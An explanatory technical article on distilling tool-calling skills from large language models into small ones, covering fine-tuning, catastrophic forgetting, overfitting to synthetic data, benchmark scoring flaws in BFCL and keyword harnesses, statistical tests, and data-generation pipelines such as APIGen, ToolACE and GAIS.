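# Distilling tool use from large language models into small ones: forgetting, overfitting to synthetic data, and their remedies

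## How a large model teaches a small one to use tools

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it cannot look up tomorrow's weather or a customer's order, and it makes mistakes in long arithmetic. Developers address these limits by connecting the model to tools, which can be search engines, calendars, calculators, code interpreters, or any other program with a documented interface. The model writes a short structured request, a program outside the model carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input as text.

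The largest models use tools well but cost a lot to run. Many developers therefore take a small language model (up to about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and train it on examples written by a larger one. They call the large model the teacher, the small one the student, and the transfer distillation. The student usually learns to use the tools covered in training, but it can lose abilities unrelated to tools, or use tools well only on examples like those it trained on.

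### One training record

Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Lyon on 12 March 2027. The model receives this request together with a list of the tools it may use. Each entry in the list is a tool schema, which gives the tool's name, a description and its parameters. Here is an invented list of two:

```json
[
  {"name": "get_forecast",
   "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city and date.",
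   "parameters": {"city": "string", "date": "string, YYYY-MM-DD"}},
  {"name": "find_trains",
   "description": "Lists trains between two cities on a date.",
   "parameters": {"origin": "string", "destination": "string",
                  "date": "string, YYYY-MM-DD"}}
]
```

The correct response is a tool call: structured text, usually in the data format JSON, that names a function and its arguments.

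```json
{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Lyon", "date": "2027-03-12"}}
```

The tool then returns its result:

```json
{"rain_probability": 0.8, "high_c": 11}
```

The record closes with an answer in plain language: rain is likely, with an 80% chance and a high of 11 °C.

The model writes the call and the final answer but never runs any code. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends the model the request and the schemas, the model returns a call, the application runs the code, the application sends the output back, and the model returns either an answer or more calls. To run the code, the application parses the JSON, looks up the function with the matching name and passes it the arguments. Parts of a call therefore have to be right to the character, which is rarely true of ordinary prose. If the student writes `get_weather`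 where the application has `get_forecast`, nothing runs, even if the choice of tool was sensible. If it writes "12 March" where the function expects "2027-03-12", the function may return an error or, worse, the forecast for another day.

*STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) defines function calling as producing the sequence of calls that solves the user's request, or a plain-language reply when no call is needed. Harder tasks take several rounds, with later calls depending on earlier results. The full record of a task is a trajectory, which *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as a sequence of reasoning, tool-use and observation steps ending in a final answer. The Lyon record is a trajectory with one round and no written reasoning.

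### Why anyone wants a small student

The main reason to distil tool use into a small model is cost. Ni and colleagues at Alibaba note that the leading models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes them expensive to run in large services and impractical to run on a device. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, add concerns about delay, privacy and dependence on another company's closed service. For example, an assistant that sends every calendar question to an outside server also sends the contents of the calendar. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes models under 7 billion parameters as cheaper, more private and more stable for structured workflows.

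Jhandi and colleagues trained a student model with only 350 million parameters on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. It passed 77.55% of the ToolBench test, compared with 26.00% for ChatGPT. However, the training examples and the test come from the same collection, and a ChatGPT-based grader judged the solutions without running the tools. The team also warns that the model may not carry over to other tool-calling frameworks. The result is good evidence that a tiny model can learn the pattern of one benchmark, but weak evidence of anything more.

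Choi and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a 235-billion-parameter one from the same family on identical problems. The small model called tools more often but solved fewer problems. It relied on simpler or redundant functions, and its calls frequently failed to execute. A small model therefore has to learn from its teacher something about which tool to use, as well as the syntax of a call.

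### The ordinary recipe

Distillation for tool use usually starts with the teacher writing examples. A developer prompts it with tool schemas and a few sample records, and it produces new requests with the calls that answer them. Filters remove bad examples, for instance by parsing each call, running it and having another model check that the result fits the request. The developer then fine-tunes the student, continuing its training on the remaining examples. These examples are called synthetic data because a model wrote them.

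The method developed over about two years. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) had no larger teacher. It had a 6.7-billion-parameter model insert calls into ordinary web text and kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. Later that year, *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang et al., 2023) used ChatGPT as the teacher. ChatGPT wrote requests and worked out solutions using 16,464 real web APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), and the team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 126,486 of the resulting pairs. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang et al., 2024) put more weight on verification and released 60,000 checked examples. Its 6.7-billion-parameter student ranked sixth at the time on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, ahead of GPT-4o. *ToolACE* (Liu et al., 2025), from a different team and first released in 2024, also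 synthesised 26,507 tools and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on dialogues generated by several model agents.

### What fine-tuning does to the student

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the student gives to each token of a fixed example answer. Write $x$ for the context (the request, the schemas and anything earlier in the record) and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens the student should produce. The training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average negative log-probability of those tokens:

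$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is zero if the student gives every target token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as any of those probabilities approaches zero. Only text that the student should write counts towards the loss. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) computes it over the assistant's turns alone. In the Lyon record, the call and the final answer would therefore count, while the request, the schemas and the tool's result would serve only as context.

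Take a shortened call, `get_forecast("Lyon")`, and suppose that it consists of five tokens with these invented probabilities:

| Target token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| `get` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| `_forecast` | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| `("` | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| `Lyon` | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| `")` | 0.98 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to about 1.05, so the loss is 1.05 / 5 = 0.21. The probability of the whole call is the product of the five token probabilities, about 0.35. Most of the loss comes from the first token, where the student could instead have started a sentence or the name of the other tool. If training raises that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, the loss drops to 0.08 and the probability of the whole call rises to 0.66.

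This loss compares the student with one fixed answer, so it penalises "Lyon, France" even if the tool would accept it. It also cannot distinguish between a student that learns to read the schema and copy the tool's name from it and one that learns to match questions about rain with the string `get_forecast`. Both reduce the loss equally well as long as the training data never changes the name.

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it. The model then computes with $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scaling factor and $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 4 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 2 × 2,000 × 16 = 64,000. Kovalenko and Redchych froze a model of about 4 billion parameters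 and trained 26 million new ones at rank 16, which took about ten hours on a single graphics card. They note that LoRA tends to learn less than full fine-tuning and to forget less. The model can still forget even though its original weights are frozen, because the addition changes what the whole model computes.

SFT on a teacher's trajectories is a form of off-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text that it did not write. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a system's way of choosing what to do next.) In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts, and the teacher or a reward scores them. Choi and colleagues, for example, reward an attempt for reaching the teacher's answer, for using the same set of tools in any order, and for making only calls that execute. The difference between the two methods is clearest after a mistake. If the teacher always writes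 the date correctly, the off-policy student never trains on the error message that follows a badly written date, yet in use it will produce such dates and get such messages. On-policy training includes these messages because the student's own errors trigger them. However, the student has to generate new attempts with working tools throughout training, whereas the teacher's trajectories need to be generated only once. Training is on-policy only if the student wrote the text, so replacing the single correct token with the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, as Ni and colleagues do in one stage of their method, does not by itself make it so.

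### Two ways the training goes wrong

Catastrophic forgetting happens when new training makes a model lose abilities it had before. Developers can detect it by testing the model before and after training on something the new data doesn't cover. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of school chemistry questions correctly, but only 58% after a developer trains it on 20,000 calls to weather, travel and calendar tools. None of the training examples mentioned chemistry, but the training changed weights that the chemistry answers depended on.

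A student overfits to synthetic data when it learns features peculiar to the generated examples, so that its performance on the trained task itself falls when those features change. A developer can detect this by giving one student two versions of a test. Suppose the student gets 92% of weather calls right when the tool is named `get_forecast`, as it was in training, but only 61% after the developer renames it `wx_lookup` and leaves the description and parameters unchanged. An obscure name might lower any model's score somewhat, so a fair test also measures how much the untrained model's score drops after the same change.

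Kovalenko and Redchych tested their student on BFCL prompts where no available function suits the request, so the right response is to make no call. The student made no call on 88.8% of these prompts before training and 75.0% after. When asked for an external rate of return, for example, it called a tool that computes the internal rate of return. All 14,999 public examples in its training data contained a call.

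Kovalenko and Redchych describe the original model's judgement on such prompts as "overwritten", which implies forgetting, and the scores before and after training fit that definition. The same facts also fit overfitting. In the training data, a tool on the right topic always meant a call, and the student may have learned that pattern and applied it where it does not hold. Which label applies depends partly on whether declining is part of the trained task, as it is under Ni and colleagues' definition of function calling, which favours overfitting. Another result also favours overfitting. The same student still declined every request in a separate set that mentioned meetings or email but needed no tool, such as drafting a reminder to paste into a chat. It could still decline in general, but had stopped doing so when a tool looked suitable and was not, a situation its training data left out.

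## Deciding what the student must keep, and measuring it

Forgetting is a problem only if somebody needs what the student forgot, so the developer has to start by deciding what the student is for. For example, a small model behind a hotel's booking form might turn each message into one of five calls and never write anything guests read. It can forget school chemistry without harm. If the hotel moves the same model into a chat window, guests will ask it about tipping customs or train strikes, and it will give wrong answers where it has lost general knowledge.

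### A student with one job

The 350-million-parameter student that Jhandi and colleagues trained is suited to running behind the booking form. They started from OPT-350M, a general text model that Meta released in 2022, and rewrote each ToolBench record as a thought, the name of an action, and the input to that action. They trained the student for a single pass through the data, about 5,860 weight updates. Its pass rate of 77.55% is the average over six groups of test requests, 1,100 in all, with group scores between 74.0% and 80.5%. It passed 79.0% of requests for tools it had not seen and 78.5% of new requests in the basic single-tool group.

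Such an even profile could mean that the student learned to use tools in general, or that the grader, which never ran a call, missed the errors that unfamiliar tools usually cause. A version of Claude passed only 2.73% of the same test, which suggests that the test also rewards ToolBench's own output pattern, which the student had trained on.

The team counts the student's narrowness as an advantage, because it no longer writes long explanations where a call should go. They tested it only on ToolBench, so they did not measure how much of OPT's general ability survived. They caution that so small a model may struggle with ambiguous requests, which people do write to booking forms. A student that only calls tools and never converses needs little general ability, but it still has to understand loose phrasing, cope when somebody renames a tool, and recognise a request that none of its tools can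 serve. An assistant needs all of that plus its knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to follow instructions.

A developer who can accept no loss of existing abilities can leave the student's weights unchanged. In *Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026), a large model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved training problems and wrote short notes on its methods, each with a trigger describing when it applies. The smaller model reads the list of triggers, selects notes, and answers with them in its prompt. The notes raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.498 to 0.675 on a task about joining tables and from 0.587 to 0.707 on spatial puzzles, but did not help on word-grouping puzzles or competition mathematics. They helped where they applied to many problems and supplied a step that the smaller model was skipping.

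This method can't overwrite anything in the student, but the notes make every request more expensive. Haiku's average cost rose from $4.40 to $7.70 per 1,000 problems. The experiments also covered only single-turn tasks without tool calls, and the one open-weight student had 27 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether a 4-billion-parameter model could learn to call tools from notes.

### Tests to run before and after training

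If the weights change, the developer needs to run the same tests before and after training, with the same prompts, settings and scoring code. With only the trained model's score, the developer cannot tell whether training destroyed an ability or the small model never had it.

| Test | What a poor result reveals | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| New requests for the trained tools | The student did not learn the task | Memorised phrasing, if the same generator wrote the test and the training data |
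| Tools absent from training | The student learned particular tools and did not learn to read a schema | Weaknesses that appear only with tools very unlike the trained ones |
| Trained tools under new names | The student matches names and ignores descriptions | Reliance on other habits of the data, such as tools that never return errors |
| Prompts that need no tool | The student calls out of habit | What the student writes instead of a call |
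| MMLU: about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Lost factual knowledge | Damage to longer answers, since the student only picks an option |
| GSM8K: about 1,300 school word problems | Lost step-by-step arithmetic reasoning | Damage to other kinds of reasoning |
| IFEval: about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | Lost instruction following | Whether the answer is correct or useful |

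The rows for trained and unseen tools can differ widely for the same student. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated office tasks, its success on similar tasks rose from 53% to 99%. With new kinds of task and some distracting extra tools, it rose from 52% to 81%. On an online shop whose tools never appeared in training, it rose from 74% to 83%. Part of the difference arises because the model started higher on the shop and had less room to improve. Even so, a developer who ran only the office test would expect a gain of 46 points and get 9 on new tools. One of their training mixtures also cut a BFCL score from 88.0 to 31.4 while the results on their own tasks looked perfect.

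Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that when a model should not call a tool, BFCL checks only whether it made a call. A student that makes no call but invents tomorrow's weather gets full marks. *When2Call* has the model choose among a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that it cannot help, and a direct answer. The direct answer is always an invention because every question requires a tool. xLAM 7B, a model built for tool calling, scored 79.8% on BFCL's irrelevance prompts and 42.7% on *When2Call*.

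Tests of general ability such as MMLU and GSM8K normally have no tool schemas in their prompts, but an assistant in use will have schemas in its prompt all the time. The developer can easily close this gap by running each test twice, once without schemas and once with a typical set. The first run shows whether the student can still answer the questions, and the second shows whether it still answers them when tools are available.

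### How BFCL checks a call

Most developers take their tool tests from BFCL. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, combined functions and prompts from experts with others that users contributed. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for another testing library, includes a typical item. The user describes a die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model sees the schema of a function named `calc_binomial_probability`, and the expected call is:

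```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

BFCL mainly checks a call without executing it. It parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function name from its arguments, and compares the tree with a reference. As Liu and colleagues explain in the APIGen paper, the check covers the function name, the required parameters and the data types. A misspelt function name therefore fails, but extra spaces don't matter. BFCL can also execute the call and check the result. This second method can accept a call that the first rejects. For example, if the reference call to a binomial probability function is `n=20, k=5, p=0.6`, then `n=20, k=15, p=0.4` gives the same probability, because 5 successes in 20 trials means 15 failures.

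The current version, V4, has 5,106 prompts in 22 categories, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of another testing library. They fall into these groups:

| Group | Prompts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live, single turn | 1,150 | Fill in one call, choose among several tools, make several calls, or choose and make several |
| Live, single turn | 1,351 | The same, with requests and function descriptions from users |
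| Irrelevance | 240 non-live, 884 live | Make no call, because no tool fits |
| Relevance | 16, all live | Make a call, because a tool does fit |
| Multi-turn | 800 | Complete a scripted conversation, in some cases with a function or a value missing |
| Memory and web search | 665 | Store and retrieve notes, or search for answers |

The four kinds of single-turn task differ only in how many tools are offered and how many calls are needed. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) notes that the calls in each task never depend on each other, so a high score doesn't show that a model can use one tool's result in the next call. The non-live prompts are also old and public. Ni and colleagues warn that public training data may already include them, so the live prompts are better evidence of a real gain.

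The mismatch in an irrelevance prompt can be easy to spot. In one, the user asks for the area of a triangle and the only tool computes body mass index. *When2Call* uses closer mismatches for this reason. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) combined the live irrelevance prompts with the live prompts that offer several tools, and found that no action was the correct choice in all 508 prompts that offered a single tool. A model could score well on that mixture by declining whenever it sees one tool, so a developer should add live prompts where the single tool is the right one.

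The multi-turn score has a more serious flaw. In two of its four categories, one turn lacks a function or a value, and the benchmark's own definition of the task has the model ask for it. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips that turn, so asking and guessing score the same there. If the model asks again on a later turn, it fails the item, because the scripted user never answers. When Liu and Han added one line telling OpenAI's gpt-5.4 not to ask, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, with no detectable change in how well it decided between acting and holding back.

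This matters for distillation because training on tool calls can make a student call tools more readily, and that alone may raise its multi-turn score. To correct for this, Liu and Han propose using BFCL's own data to test the same request with and without the missing information. The model gets credit for acting on the complete version and for holding back on the incomplete one, so always acting or never acting scores 50%.

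Two practical details can also spoil a before-and-after comparison. The first is how the model receives the tool descriptions. A developer can paste them into the prompt as text or pass them through the model server's function-calling interface, and both runs have to use the same method. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes both modes. Liu and Han cite a case in which one model went from 0.00 to 0.96 on BFCL V4 when only the serving adapter, the software between the model and the benchmark, changed. The second detail is how the summary scores are calculated. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page of the official software package, states that the summary scores count any category the developer did not run as zero, so category scores are safer to compare.

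### When the scorer is wrong

BFCL parses a call before scoring it, but some scorers only look for keywords, and their scores can be badly misleading. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compares two small Spanish-language models for cybersecurity, with about 660 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They scored 0.660 and 0.650 on the project's own tool-use test. In ordinary use, the smaller model wrote well-formed calls, but nobody had ever seen the larger one write any. The scorer gave credit if the expected tool's name appeared anywhere in the response, so the larger model could score 0.650 with prose that mentioned tools.

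Santillana replaced this scorer with stricter checks. In one, the model receives real examples from its own training data, including the text that declares the tools, and completes them by always choosing the most probable token. A response passes only if it contains a well-formed JSON object with a name and arguments, inside the markers that delimit a tool call. The smaller model passed on all six examples, while the larger one passed on none in repeated runs of four to six examples. Another check measures the probability that the model gives to the marker that opens a tool call. For the larger model, it was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

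A student can pass the reproduction check by reciting its training data, so another test uses 238 new prompts with internet addresses and vulnerability numbers that the training data lacks. Of these, 166 need a tool call and 72 do not. The scoring records separately whether the model opened a call, chose the right tool and copied the right value into the call. After a short round of further training had repaired the larger model, 98.8% of the calls it made on its training examples were exact copies of the training answers. It still passed 53.6% of the new prompts that needed a call, so it had learned to do more than recite those answers.

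Scoring errors can make a model look worse or better than it is. The project's software once reported that the repaired model had made no calls on eight prompts, when it had made all eight, because the decoding step had deleted the markers before the scorer looked for them. Even the strict scorer at first accepted any non-empty value as an argument. Fixing this bug cut the smaller model's score on four of the tools from 72.6% to 47.4%. Before trusting any score, a developer should read a few dozen raw outputs next to the marks they received.

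Santillana also fine-tuned two versions of the smaller model with identical settings. The first was trained on 17,801 records, made up of 2,801 tool-use examples and 15,000 examples of reasoning about security. The second was trained on the same records plus about 4,443 that GLM-5.3, a much larger model, had generated from public vulnerability records and detection rules.

| Result on new prompts | Before tuning | Tuned | Tuned with teacher's data added |
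|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call (166 prompts) | 42.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| No call on general questions (48 prompts) | 35.4% | 0% | 6.3% |
| No call on conceptual questions that mention a command, address or vulnerability (23 prompts) | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The tuning improved the model's tool calls but removed most of its already limited ability to withhold them. Tuned without the teacher's data, the model called a tool on 70 of the 72 prompts that needed none. The top row doesn't show this loss, so a developer who looked only there would have judged the tuning a clear success. Almost every reply in the tool-use examples was a call, and nothing in them taught the model when to refrain.

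Adding the teacher's data made no measurable difference to the calls. Five prompts went from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to +3.6 points. This rules out a large benefit from that addition but not a small one. It is weak evidence about distillation in general, because Santillana trained each version once, and the teacher's records made up only a fifth of the mixture and were added to examples that already taught the calls.

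### How large a difference has to be

BFCL's non-live irrelevance category has 240 prompts. Suppose the untrained model correctly makes no call on 180 of them, or 75%. Another 240 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates by how much:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{240}} \approx 0.028$$

The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is 75% plus or minus 5.5 points. If the trained model were tested on a separate set of 240 prompts, both scores would have this error. The standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, and a change would have to reach about 7.7 points, or 19 prompts, to be unlikely to be due to chance.

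Using the same 240 prompts both times gives a sharper test, because prompts with the same outcome in both runs drop out of the comparison. Only those that changed matter. If training had no real effect, about as many should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the heads and tails of a fair coin. Suppose 20 prompts changed. A split of 15 losses to 5 gains would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which passes the conventional 5% threshold, and a split of 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, which does not. With 20 changes, then, the smallest fall that means anything is 10 prompts, or 4.2 points. With 60 changes the split has to reach 39 to 21, a fall of 7.5 points. A fall of three points, or seven prompts, passes only if at most one prompt moved the other way. (Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test.)

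The calculation accounts for chance in the choice of prompts, but not for chance in training. Santillana trained the larger model twice with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, and compared the two runs at the same point in training. One correctly withheld a call on 38.9% of the 72 no-call prompts and the other on 56.9%. The results differed on thirteen prompts, all in the same direction. By the McNemar test, the probability of so one-sided a split is about 1 in 5,000 if the two models are equally likely to be correct. The two models did behave differently, but because only the seed had changed, the difference is not evidence about the data or the method.

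Changing the training sample has a similar effect. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports BFCL scores for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on four separate 50,000-example slices of one dataset. Irrelevance detection ranged from 65.8% to 69.2%, so a developer who compared two recipes with one run each could mistake a three-point gap for an improvement. Relevance detection rose from 81.25% to 87.5% on all four slices, but the category has only 16 prompts, so the gain is one more correct answer, 14 instead of 13.

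Checking many scores at once produces more false alarms. With 22 BFCL categories and a 5% threshold, a developer should expect about one apparent change even if training did nothing. Santillana ran 36 comparisons in one experiment, and four remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One of the four showed that a model trained on a more varied set was better at withholding calls, but the difference did not hold up when a partial second run with the less varied set withheld calls just as well.

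## Producing and filtering the teacher's examples

Many of the faults these tests find, such as the needless tool calls of Santillana's student, start in the training data. To fix them, a developer usually has to go back to the step where the teacher wrote the examples.

APIGen and ToolACE are early pipelines for producing and filtering the teacher's examples. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer one, GAIS.

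### Finding or inventing tools

Liu and colleagues built APIGen on real tools. They began with the 16,464 web APIs in ToolBench and removed any that had unreadable documentation, took no parameters, or returned errors or timed out in a trial call. They added 134 Python functions to the 3,539 APIs that remained. Because these tools work, the pipeline can run every call that the teacher writes.

ToolACE adds invented tools to real ones for variety. Liu et al. had a large model read manuals and API documentation and list what software in each field might do, such as fetch a stock price or send an email. A model then wrote new tool definitions by combining some of these functions with an existing definition and adding parameters, constraints or new data types. The tools cover 390 fields, compared with 21 in APIGen. The invented tools have no working code, so another model has to make up their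 results.

To compare the data, Liu et al. trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples from each collection. It scored 58.2 overall on BFCL with ToolACE's data, 40.5 with APIGen's and 24.9 with ToolLLM's. ToolACE led APIGen by only 5 points on the older single-turn prompts (87.0 against 81.9), but by 28 points on the live ones (71.4 against 43.2). APIGen's data also lacked examples in which no tool fits, and filtering cannot add examples that the teacher never wrote.

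A collection of tools can cover many subjects but few kinds of action. Shi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the tools in ToolLLM, ToolACE and a more recent Nvidia collection, Nemotron. More than three quarters of the tools in each only look up information, and few change a record or process data. They suggest that a model asked to invent tools tends to produce the most common kind, and that public web services that require no registration are mostly lookups too.

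GAIS therefore starts from the source code of real Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer an application's functions to models through a shared standard. A language model rewrites each tool as a Python function that runs offline, along with tests that the function has to pass. If the function keeps failing, the model may simplify its internal logic but not its inputs and outputs. This process kept 9,488 of 14,395 tools and 707 of 1,174 servers, and 4,157 of the remaining tools were simplified. Experts examined 100 of the simplified tools and found that 94 still did their main job.

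### Writing and solving the requests

In APIGen, the teacher writes the request and its answer together. Its prompt contains one or more tools, a few sample records, and a template that asks for a single call, a choice among several tools, several calls, or the last two combined. Some templates ask for ambiguous or misspelled requests, because a teacher with the schema in its prompt can easily write requests that repeat the schema's wording. Records that pass all the checks join the pool of samples for later prompts.

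ToolACE generates conversations in which one model plays the user, another the assistant and a third the tool. The assistant can call a tool, ask for missing information, summarise a result or answer without a tool. The pipeline generates each assistant turn several times and keeps a turn only if the assistant makes the same decision each time.

GAIS plans the solution before writing the request. The pipeline maps which tools depend on which others, as a refund depends on first finding the order, and plans a path through the more difficult ones. A model turns this path into a task with a user request, the starting state of the data, and a reference list of calls. Two models then act out the conversation, and the one playing the assistant does not receive the reference list. The resulting records average 5.5 calls and 4.3 dependencies between calls, compared with 1.7 and 0.08 in ToolACE's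 records.

### What each check removes

APIGen runs three checks in order. The format check parses the JSON and rejects functions or arguments that do not exist. The execution check runs the call and rejects it if the tool returns an error. In the last check, a second language model reads the request, the available functions and the results, and decides whether the call did what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues asked four teachers for 40,000 examples each:

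| Teacher | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed meaning | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 (38%) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

The published counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to 39,000, so 1,000 examples are missing. The weakest teacher needed 2.9 attempts for each example kept and the strongest needed 1.2, which offsets some of the saving from a cheap teacher. The 60,000 public examples come from the two strongest teachers.

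When the team put the rejected examples back into the training data, the students' BFCL scores fell, and the 1.3-billion-parameter student lost more than the 6.7-billion one.

ToolACE can't run its invented tools, so its rule check compares each call with the tool's definition. The function must be on the list, the required parameters must be present, and the values must match the expected patterns. Language models then check for invented arguments, answers that don't complete the task, and simulated results that don't fit the tool's definition. Liu et al. split the checking this way because a single model asked to judge a whole record did poorly. They trained one student on unchecked data, one on data that passed the rule check, and one on data that passed both checks. Each check raised the overall score, even though it left fewer training examples.

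GAIS has a reference solution for every task, so it runs the assistant's calls and the reference calls from the same starting state and keeps the record if both leave the data in the same final state. Lookups don't change the data, so for those tasks the assistant's calls have to include all the reference calls. Shi and colleagues kept 6,718 of 12,490 records (54%). They report 2,282 mismatched states and 4,627 mismatched calls, which together exceed the 5,772 records they dropped, so some records probably failed both comparisons.

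### Errors that survive the checks

A call can run without error and still not do what the user asked. If the user asks for Saturday's forecast in Lyon and the teacher writes Friday's date, the JSON parses, the date has the right format, and the tool returns a real forecast. In APIGen, only the check on meaning, which a model performs, could catch this mistake. Of the calls that ran, it rejected 6% of those from DeepSeek-V2 and 34% of those from Mixtral-8x7B. These figures leave out mistakes the checking model missed, which may well include the kinds it would make itself.

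Other calls that survive filtering contain values the user never gave. Liu et al. print a sample record from ToolACE's data in which a user asks for the number of live soccer events, basketball statistics for the 2025 season and the latest media about the Lakers. The target calls include a US English locale, a time zone of −4.0 and the team ID 13, none of which the request mentions. ToolACE checks for invented arguments, so unless an unprinted system prompt supplied these values, the check missed them. Such errors are hard to see when a model simulates the tool, because it can return Lakers news for any ID, while a real service might return another team's.

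A student trained on this record cannot work out the ID 13 from its context. It can reduce its loss only by memorising the ID or guessing, so it learns to fill in an ID when it should look one up or ask. A simple rule can catch many of these cases by requiring every argument value to appear in the request, an earlier tool result or the schema's defaults, with exceptions for values that the model has to convert, such as "tomorrow" into a date.

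The developer also needs to read a random sample of the examples that passed. If 10 out of 200 are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 points, and a set of 60,000 contains roughly 3,000 bad examples. GAIS needs the same inspection because a language model also wrote its reference solutions. A wrong reference makes the pipeline keep wrong records and discard correct ones.

Filtering can also make the data easier. Shi and colleagues found that most failed runs had skipped a necessary earlier step, such as looking up a value before using it. This can only happen in tasks with dependent calls, so filtering probably reduces the share of such tasks in the data. A developer can check by comparing the average number of calls per record before and after filtering.

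Developers can make other changes at this stage to prevent overfitting, such as renaming tools and injecting failures into their results.

### Matching difficulty to the student

Even a correct example may teach the student little or nothing if it is too hard or too easy. A model with half a billion parameters may be unable to learn from a long chain of dependent calls, and a model that already handles simple requests gains little from more of them. Liu et al. therefore compute the student's fine-tuning loss on each example before training and use it as a measure of difficulty to choose among the examples. The loss tends to be higher when the prompt includes more tools, when the answer uses more of them, and when the request is worded less like the tool's description.

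A small trial set gives the limits of the useful range of losses. The loss on examples that the untrained student already answers correctly sets the lower limit, and the loss on examples that remain difficult after training sets the upper one. If these limits were 0.10 and 1.50, the shortened Lyon call, with a loss of 0.21, would fall inside the range. An example with a loss of 0.04 would be too easy, so the pipeline would prompt the model playing the user to write a request that needs more tools or strays further from the tool's description. An example with a loss of 2.3 would be too hard, so the pipeline would prompt for a simpler request.

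To test the idea, Liu et al. sorted their data by loss and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the 60,000 easiest, the 60,000 middle and the 60,000 hardest examples. The middle set did slightly better than the other two. In a separate comparison, the student scored 59.2 overall on BFCL when it rated the examples' difficulty itself, 57.6 when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rated it, and 57.7 when a 14-billion-parameter one did. These differences are small and the paper gives one score per condition, so this is weak evidence for using the student's own loss.

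An example may also have a high loss because it is wrong rather than hard, as with the invented team ID. Errors that pass the checks will therefore end up among the examples that seem hardest, which may be part of the reason the hardest set did worse than the middle one. The error checks have to come before any selection by loss.

Shi and colleagues got a different result with a different measure. Gemini rated the difficulty of each tool from 1 to 5, and they trained an 8-billion-parameter student on records using tools rated 4 or 5, on records using easier tools, and on both. The harder records worked better than the easier ones, and the full set worked best, though it was also the largest. The two findings can both be true because more than 80% of ToolACE's tools are rated 1 or 2 on Gemini's scale, so a "hard" example in that collection may still use a simple tool. Neither result suggests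 keeping only the easy examples, which teachers tend to generate without guidance.

### Whether synthetic data does harm in itself

Some researchers worry that model-written data harms a student even after careful filtering. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested this on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. They generated seven versions of each dataset, from repetitive to varied, by replacing some of the questions with paraphrases of others or changing the number of story topics. They fine-tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on these datasets and measured each model's loss on human-written data.

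More varied generated data generally produced better students, but all these students did worse than those trained on the same amount of real data. Replacing as little as 10% of the real data with generated data raised the loss. A developer who has plenty of real tool-use records should therefore use them.

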